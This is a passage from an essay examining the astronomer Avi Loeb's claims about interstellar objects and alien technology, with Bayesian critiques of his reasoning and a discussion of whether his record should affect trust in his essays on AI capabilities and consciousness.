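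Loeb disputed this on Medium. *Peak-Brightness Localization of the CNEOS 2014-01-08 (IM1) Fireball* defends the location because the satellites recorded it directly, and because the line from the first flash to the brightest one matches the catalogue's direction of travel. The truck doesn't affect the position the satellites recorded, so that part of the reply is fair. But the matching line comes from the same government sensors, and it cannot show whether they measured the speed correctly.

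### 3I/ATLAS

Within weeks of the discovery of 3I/ATLAS in July 2025, Loeb had a list of its anomalies, including an orbit close to the plane of the planets. He suggested the object could be an alien spacecraft. Most researchers thought it was a comet, and NASA announced the same conclusion that November. Jalopnik's *Controversial Scientist Avi Loeb Is Lashing Out At NASA And Other Researchers* quotes him contrasting imaginative scientists with those who show "the arrogance of expertise".

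In March 2026, astronomers reported that the water in 3I/ATLAS had about one atom of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, for every 152 of ordinary hydrogen, some 43 times the proportion on Earth. Fusion reactors can burn deuterium, and the science writer Brian Dunning says in *Astronomer Avi Loeb is still a crackpot* that Loeb took the result as a possible sign of nuclear fuel. Dunning objected that water from a cold, old planetary system should be rich in deuterium anyway. His post is mostly abuse, but this objection is good. He also says Loeb had by then conceded that 3I/ATLAS was probably a comet, while insisting that considering other possibilities was good science. If so, the remaining argument is mainly about whether the alien hypothesis was worth raising.

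### The gadget with artificial intelligence

The July 2023 New York Times article on the expedition contains the most direct link between these disputes and AI. The reporter wrote that Loeb thought discoveries like the one he was announcing might be how scientists find evidence of alien life. Loeb said not to expect biological creatures: "It's most likely a technological gadget with artificial intelligence."

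Charbonneau took "it" to mean IM1, but the word could just as well mean whatever alien thing scientists eventually find. In the interview AlterNet reported, Loeb was plainly talking about IM1, and he was more cautious, saying that "potentially it could be a spacecraft".

If he did mean IM1, the remark goes far beyond his evidence. The object would have to be interstellar, artificial and equipped with AI. For the combination to be more likely than not, each condition would need a probability of about 80 percent on average, given the ones before it. Scientists dispute whether the object was interstellar, and the beads provide no evidence that it carried AI, since a melted drop of iron can't show whether it was once part of a computer. If Loeb meant alien technology in general, the remark is an ordinary opinion among people who search for it, and IM1 has no bearing on whether he is right.

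None of the scientists in the article addressed the point about AI. Brown talked about speeds. Don Brownlee, an astronomer who had collected similar beads from the seabed in the 1970s, explained what nickel and oxygen could reveal about their origin. Desch said that Loeb's wild claims were "polluting good science" and that several colleagues now refused to review his papers. Those refusals are worrying, because a journal's decision to accept or reject a paper is less informative if the people best able to find its errors won't review it.

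### Wright's complaint

Wright had kept fairly quiet about Loeb until 18 July 2023, when he published a blunt post on his blog, AstroWright. EarthSky later republished it with light edits as *Avi Loeb and 'Oumuamua. Why the controversy?* (Wright, 2023). Wright praised Loeb's work on the early universe and said that a lecture by Loeb on keeping a small part of one's research for far-out ideas had strongly influenced him. But he thought Loeb's recent claims about comets and spacecraft struck experts as "terribly naïve" at best, and often as simply wrong. He noted that Loeb had no formal training in planetary science.

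Wright was at least as annoyed by Loeb's conduct. He complained that Loeb compares himself to Galileo in his book and makes specialists who have spent their careers on comets look stubborn and short-sighted. He also recalled Loeb's outburst at Jill Tarter, one of the most respected figures in SETI, whom Loeb accused of not doing enough for the field. Loeb later apologised to her. Loeb's conduct is fair to criticise, but it has no bearing on what 'Oumuamua was.

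Wright gave Loeb some backhanded credit for making the search for alien technology more respectable, writing that SETI looks "practically mainstream" next to Loeb's claims. He still judged Loeb's work "unambiguously counterproductive" because it alienates researchers and misinforms the public.

Wright said the experts had been silent earlier because they found Loeb so outrageous that they didn't bother to reply, so the public heard only Loeb. Wright had to read the whole book and check each argument with two colleagues, which took months. His explanation is relevant to AI, although he wasn't writing about it, because AI researchers have even less reason to spend that much time on a Medium post by an astronomer.

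### Should the record count against the AI essays?

In a *track-record argument*, a critic decides how far to trust someone's new claim by looking at how their earlier ones turned out. Desch used one when he said that Loeb's role cast doubt on the White House's UFO council, but the old claims and the new job were both about aliens. Wright, Brown and Fernando did not extend their criticism to AI. Charbonneau was interested in projection, not reliability, and Wilkins objected to an analogy in the AI writing itself. None of these critics inferred from bad astronomy that Loeb's essays on AI were bad, though readers may be tempted to.

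The disputes over 'Oumuamua and IM1 would be weak evidence that Loeb's AI essays are wrong. If he is about as likely to suggest alien technology when an object is a comet as when it is a spacecraft, his suggestion should barely change anyone's view of what the object is, and it doesn't make a spacecraft less likely. Similarly, his view that consciousness emerges in sufficiently complex systems is poor evidence for that claim, but it doesn't count against it.

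Judging an argument takes even less trust in the writer than judging an opinion, because a reader can check the steps. The claim that GPT-4 had 100 trillion connections would still be false if Loeb had been right about IM1. His worry that a pause would push AI research into secret programmes would be just as serious if it came from an anonymous blogger.

The record is more useful for deciding what to check. Loeb tends to be more confident in public than in journals. The 2018 paper ended with an "exotic scenario", and Wright and Desch found his later book much less cautious. The 2024 paper on the beads uses the word "spherules" without implying an origin, but Loeb had already announced in June 2023 that he had recovered fragments of the meteor. Most of his AI essays have no cautious journal version to compare them with.

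He has also relied heavily on impressive figures that he could not verify. The 99.999 percent figure at least came from an official letter, while the 100 trillion figure had much less support. In both cases the precision made the claim sound better established than it was.

Loeb's treatment of rival explanations for 'Oumuamua is a less exact guide to his AI writing. He held natural explanations to a higher standard than his own light-sail hypothesis. He is fairer to his opponents in the parenting essay, but he neglects the possibility that an AI might have mistaken goals rather than rebel. The 'Oumuamua dispute gives readers a reason to look for that kind of omission.

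Loeb's excellent record in cosmology is a bad reason to trust him on AI. Wright's complaint that cosmology doesn't qualify anyone to overrule comet specialists applies more strongly to machine learning, which is much further from Loeb's own field.

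## Loeb's defence of speculation, and whether it works for AI

Loeb's usual answer to his critics is that science needs people who are willing to speculate. He makes this case mostly about aliens, but many of his AI essays depend on it too. It combines four claims, and some are much better than others:

1. Discoveries come from anomalies, observations that the standard explanation did not lead people to expect.
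2. Experts mistake what is familiar for what is true.
3. Ridicule keeps young scientists away from unpopular questions.
4. More data will settle the argument, so speculative searches deserve money.

### Collecting anomalies

Loeb gave a good example of the first claim in *Avi Loeb on Taking Aliens Seriously*, an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast. When Loeb was a postdoc, gravitational lensing, the bending of light by massive objects, became a popular subject. Astronomers then realised that images of galaxy clusters published decades earlier already showed giant arcs of bent light, which people had seen and ignored.

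Hardly anyone disputes that anomalies matter. Steven Novella, a neurologist and co-founder of the New England Skeptical Society (NESS), thinks scientists should explore the alien hypothesis without shame, because a discovery would be hugely valuable even if the probability is low. But in The NESS's *Avi Loeb and the Alien Technology Hypothesis* (2025), he criticises Loeb for "anomaly hunting", which means looking through an object's features for odd ones, then calculating how unlikely each was as if he had been interested in only that feature all along.

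For example, Loeb calculated a 0.005 percent chance that 3I/ATLAS would pass as close as it did to Venus, Mars and Jupiter. Novella asked why those three. There are 56 ways to choose three planets out of eight, and Loeb could presumably have found a reason for aliens to visit most of them. The object also didn't pass very close to Venus, since it stayed almost as far from the planet as the Sun is.

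Novella gets one calculation wrong. Loeb put the chance of a backwards orbit within five degrees of the Earth's orbital plane at 0.2 percent. Novella put it at 2.7 percent, because five degrees either side is 10 degrees out of 360. But an orbit can tilt in three dimensions, and Loeb's figure is correct if all orientations are equally likely. Novella's better objection is that Loeb already knew which way the object was going when he suggested that its backwards orbit was meant to make it harder for our rockets to intercept.

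To see why the order matters, suppose a comet has 20 independent features, each with a 5 percent chance of looking odd. The chance that none looks odd is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent, so at least one looks odd about 64 percent of the time. According to IBTimes UK's *What If 3I/ATLAS Is AI/ATLAS?*, the Princeton astrophysicist Josh Winn made essentially this objection, saying the real question was how likely any trajectory would be to have some feature that looked interesting afterwards.

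This doesn't completely answer Loeb. On average, only one of the 20 features would look odd, but the title of an essay Loeb published in March 2026 refers to 22 anomalies. If each feature had a 5 percent chance of looking odd, he would have had to check about 440 to find that many by luck. But the features of a comet aren't independent. A comet that formed around another star, from different material, could differ from ours in many ways at once, so a long list of oddities might have a single ordinary cause.

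Loeb replied to Winn in December 2025 with an essay on whether people should pay attention to anomalies nobody had forecast. According to Primetimer, an entertainment site, he answered that anomalies are unexpected by definition and that scientists should document them anyway. Its article gives the example of hot Jupiters, giant planets that orbit very close to their stars, which astronomers found without having predicted them.

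Loeb is right about the measurements, but Winn was asking for predictions from the claim that the object might be technology. Hot Jupiters support Winn, because the first one found around a sunlike star was a surprise, yet its discoverers could make predictions immediately. When they announced it in 1995, they said it orbited about every four days, so anyone with a good enough instrument could check whether the star wobbled on that schedule, and another team soon did.

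Loeb suggested that 3I/ATLAS might turn towards the Earth after passing behind the Sun. It didn't, and he then called it "most likely natural" while still stressing its anomalies, as Novella recounted in The NESS's *What Happened to Comet 3I/Atlas* (2026). Novella thinks Loeb had arranged to look good either way: if the object was alien, he would be a genius, and if it wasn't, he would be someone who had always said it was probably a comet. That is a little unfair, because anyone who gives an unlikely idea a small chance is in the same position. Doing so is fine as long as they say how small the chance is and how they arrived at it.

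In July 2025 Loeb wrote that 3I/ATLAS was by far most likely a natural object. By October he put the chance that it was not fully natural at 30–40 percent, a figure quoted in Freethought Blogs' *The illogical logic of Avi Loeb and the 3I/ATLAS clown show* (2025). The post is very rude about him, but its demand that he show his working is reasonable.

### How likely were aliens in the first place?

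The philosopher Cowie (2023), in *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, thought that Loeb's opponents had left a hole in their argument. They had mostly shown that natural explanations of 'Oumuamua were possible, which Loeb never denied. He just thought they were very improbable. In his 2021 book he multiplied the odds against several features and concluded that a natural 'Oumuamua would be about one in a trillion. (This counts a steady spin and a smooth push as separate thousand-to-one coincidences, although whatever made the push smooth could easily have kept the spin steady.)

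Cowie himself objects that Loeb's argument needs there to be a reasonable chance that alien artifacts are here at all. He imagines coming home to hear the church music that his grandfather loved. His grandfather's presence would explain the music perfectly, but he is long dead. Nobody knows whether alien light sails are a similarly unlikely explanation. Even if a million civilisations had each launched one small probe like Voyager 2, we might have almost no chance of ever encountering one of the probes.

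In his book, Loeb appeals to Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be the truth. Cowie objects that the last explanation left may be worse than the ones already ruled out. Loeb also complains that the field "doesn't need more cautious detectives". The reviewer for Centauri Dreams (2021) answered that caution is part of the scientific method.

The list may also be incomplete. Engineers know most of the ways a bridge can collapse, but astronomers have seen very few small objects from other stars. The astronomer Karen Meech gave Cowie the example of Pan, a small moon of Saturn that looked so bizarre at first that no theory could account for it. Simulations later reproduced its shape. Cowie concedes that allowing for explanations nobody has thought of lets Loeb's opponents reject his explanation almost whatever the evidence, but he thinks past cases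 like Pan justify allowing for them.

Suppose the odds that an interstellar object is alien technology start at one in a million, and that the evidence is 1,000 times more likely if the object is alien technology than if it is natural. Multiplying the two gives odds of about one in 1,000, so the object is still almost certainly natural even though the evidence is very strong.

Loeb replies that a starting figure like one in a million is itself a guess. He told Carroll that prejudice should not guide scientists, and that it would be arrogant to assume we are special when about half of sunlike stars have an Earth-sized planet in the zone where water could be liquid. *Astronomical Anomalies* (2023) likewise warns against trusting gut feeling about 'Oumuamua, because the answer depends so heavily on prior information. Carroll was suspicious of the appeal to modesty. He argued that assuming we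 are typical also means assuming that the rest of the universe is like here, which is quite presumptuous.

Loeb is right that nobody knows the starting odds, and Cowie agrees with him. But this weakens Loeb's case at least as much as his critics' case. With the same evidence, starting odds of one in 100 would make alien technology a ten-to-one favourite, while one in a billion would leave it at one in a million. To reach 30–40 percent from that evidence, Loeb would have to start at around one in 2,000, and he would need a reason for choosing that number.

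*When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (Szocik and Loeb, 2026), Loeb's most careful defence, avoids the problem by arguing that an odd object can deserve more telescope time even if nobody believes it is artificial. Szocik and Loeb accept Cowie's points about starting odds and unknown natural explanations. They want investigators to name the main anomaly and the competing explanations, work out what each explanation predicts, and withdraw special priority once a natural explanation is adequate or more observations are unlikely to help. They also say that a rating on the Loeb Scale, Loeb's system for classifying interstellar objects, is not a probability of alien origin.

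These are good rules, but Loeb has not followed them very well. *The Loeb Scale* (Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb, 2025) put 3I/ATLAS at Level 4, the first level at which alien technology is formally considered, partly because its diameter was estimated at 20 kilometres and there was no sign of gas. A ball that size with the density of water would weigh about 4 trillion tonnes, but by March 2026 Loeb put the mass at about a billion tonnes. Telescopes had also found plenty of gas. Yet his list of anomalies had grown from eight to 22. If new anomalies keep replacing the ones that shrink or disappear, the rule about when to stop will never apply.

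### Are experts like chatbots?

Loeb told Carroll that a caveman who found a cell phone would call it a shiny rock, because he had seen rocks all his life. Loeb later repeated the insult by comparing comet experts to AI systems that only reflect their training data.

Experts do sometimes miss things for this reason, but they were right that 3I/ATLAS was a comet. It is sensible to guess that a new object is of a familiar kind when that kind is common, and noticing a strange comet takes some knowledge of ordinary ones. Knowing too little about past work can also be a problem, as too little training data can be for an AI. Wright complained in a 2019 essay that many of Loeb's papers started from scratch on subjects with a large existing literature, such as what happens to comets in interstellar space.

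The comparison is also awkward for Loeb because, in his May 2024 essay for The Debrief, he had resisted the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that ChatGPT was "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". About eighteen months later he was accusing comet experts of being much like ChatGPT as Chomsky described it. Szocik and Loeb take a more balanced view. They would use AI to pick out unusual objects, but warn that it may misclassify unfamiliar ones and should not decide by itself whether something is technology.

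### Ridicule and young scientists

In a 2021 Scientific American interview, *Astronomer Avi Loeb Says Aliens Have Visited, and He's Not Kidding*, Loeb said that young postdocs he had worked with "froze" and stopped working on anything related to aliens. He said he was sure people had warned them about their careers. This was partly a guess, but it is plausible because postdocs depend on senior scientists for their next job. Loeb also published an essay called "Academic Harassment" on 12 February 2026.

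The best support for this claim comes from a 2019 essay by Wright, written four years before his blunt post about Loeb. Wright praised Loeb for using the protection of tenure to explore unpopular ideas, which is what tenure is for. He reminded astronomers who mocked the subject on Twitter that his students and Loeb's could read what they wrote, and that the light-sail paper's first author was a postdoc.

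The astronomer Bryan Gaensler had objected that aliens can explain anything because a theorist can always give them new powers. Wright replied that most interesting theories start out vague. Even Einstein miscalculated the bending of starlight at first, and he once concluded in a paper that gravitational waves don't exist.

Wright defended the subject, but not everything Loeb said about it. He found Loeb's certainty about 'Oumuamua unwarranted and his public statements much less cautious than his papers. Since the press will predictably sensationalise claims about aliens, Wright thought scientists had a particular duty to demand extraordinary evidence. These criticisms concern how Loeb argues and need not scare anyone away from the topic.

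Loeb can be discouraging himself. In the Scientific American interview, he called his most vocal critics "relatively mediocre scientists" and compared untestable physics such as string theory to being high on drugs, which might make a young string theorist feel unwelcome.

### What should get the money?

Loeb's best funding argument does not depend on 'Oumuamua. Astronomers want telescopes costing billions of dollars to look for oxygen around distant planets, as a possible sign of life. But oxygen can form without life, and Loeb points out that the Earth had little of it for roughly its first two billion years, despite having plenty of microbes. The same telescopes could look for chlorofluorocarbons, which people have made for refrigerators and which are not known to form naturally in any quantity. He says this would need no additional instruments. A search that cheap is worth doing even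 if the chance of success is small.

Expensive searches are harder to defend. In December 2025, according to Primetimer, Loeb complained that scientists had spent $90 million searching for sterile neutrinos, a hypothetical particle, while neglecting the anomalies of the comet 3I/ATLAS. The search found no sterile neutrinos, but a good experiment of that kind rules out particles with particular properties. It is much less clear what failing to find alien technology on one comet would rule out.

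Loeb also wanted NASA to turn a Mars rover around and drive it for several days to inspect a cylinder that he admitted was probably debris from a human spacecraft. More data is nearly always useful, but Novella objected that the detour would take the rover away from better work.

### Does this work for AI?

Loeb's defence works rather well for claims about what AI can do, because speculation about abilities can lead to a test quite quickly. 'Oumuamua can no longer be observed, but a researcher who sees an AI system do something strange can usually run the system again with one thing changed.

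In the May 2024 essay, Loeb wrote that people had a good chance of encountering superhuman intelligence, from aliens or AI, within a decade. He answered the complaint that language models hallucinate by saying that many of his summer interns do too. He expected AI to make trivial mistakes on some tasks while being superhuman at others.

By December 2026 this looked like a good description. As early as July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Yet leading models of that year often misread analog clocks. Chomsky's claim that these programs have severe limits has become much less plausible, although he could still be right that they reason very differently from people.

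Loeb deserves a little credit for this. OpenAI's leaders had written in May 2023 that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and many other people expected something similar. Loeb based his reasoning on the number of connections, which is a poor guide. He also gave no probability, so it is hard to judge how well he did. Because he forecast an encounter with aliens *or* AI, being right about AI would not be evidence that he was right about aliens.

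His defence works much less well for machine free will and moral standing, because there is no agreed test for either. People disagree about the starting odds for 'Oumuamua but can calculate how a light sail should move, whereas for a conscious machine they also disagree about what would count as evidence. More data may not help, since a language model might talk movingly about its feelings whether or not it has any. Cowie's point about unknown explanations also applies, because behaviour that looks like free will could have a cause nobody has thought of.

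Loeb might answer that the stakes are too high to wait for a test. IBTimes UK's *Avi Loeb 'Visibly Frustrated' As NASA Ignores 3I/ATLAS Anomalies At Live Event* (2025) quotes him as saying that scientists have a duty to consider low-probability events when "the implications are huge". He makes a similar argument in his book, calling it "'Oumuamua's wager" after Pascal's argument for believing in God. He argues that treating 'Oumuamua as alien would do good even if it were wrong, because it would encourage space research.

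High stakes are a good reason to think about an unlikely possibility, but not to believe it. With AI, they also don't show what to do, because the stakes are high on both sides. If AI systems can suffer, keeping them under permanent control might be a terrible wrong. If they can't, and some are dangerous, giving them freedom could be a disaster that benefits nobody. Choosing between these risks requires at least a rough probability for each. A 10 percent chance that a system can suffer would justify spending a lot to protect it, while a one-in-a-billion chance would justify spending very little.

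Szocik and Loeb's rules would help here, because Loeb could say how likely he thinks it is that a particular AI system is conscious, and what finding would lower his estimate. He currently gives neither for his claim that consciousness emerges above some level of complexity. The claim is therefore harder to defend than his light sail hypothesis, which at least led to predictions that other astronomers could check.
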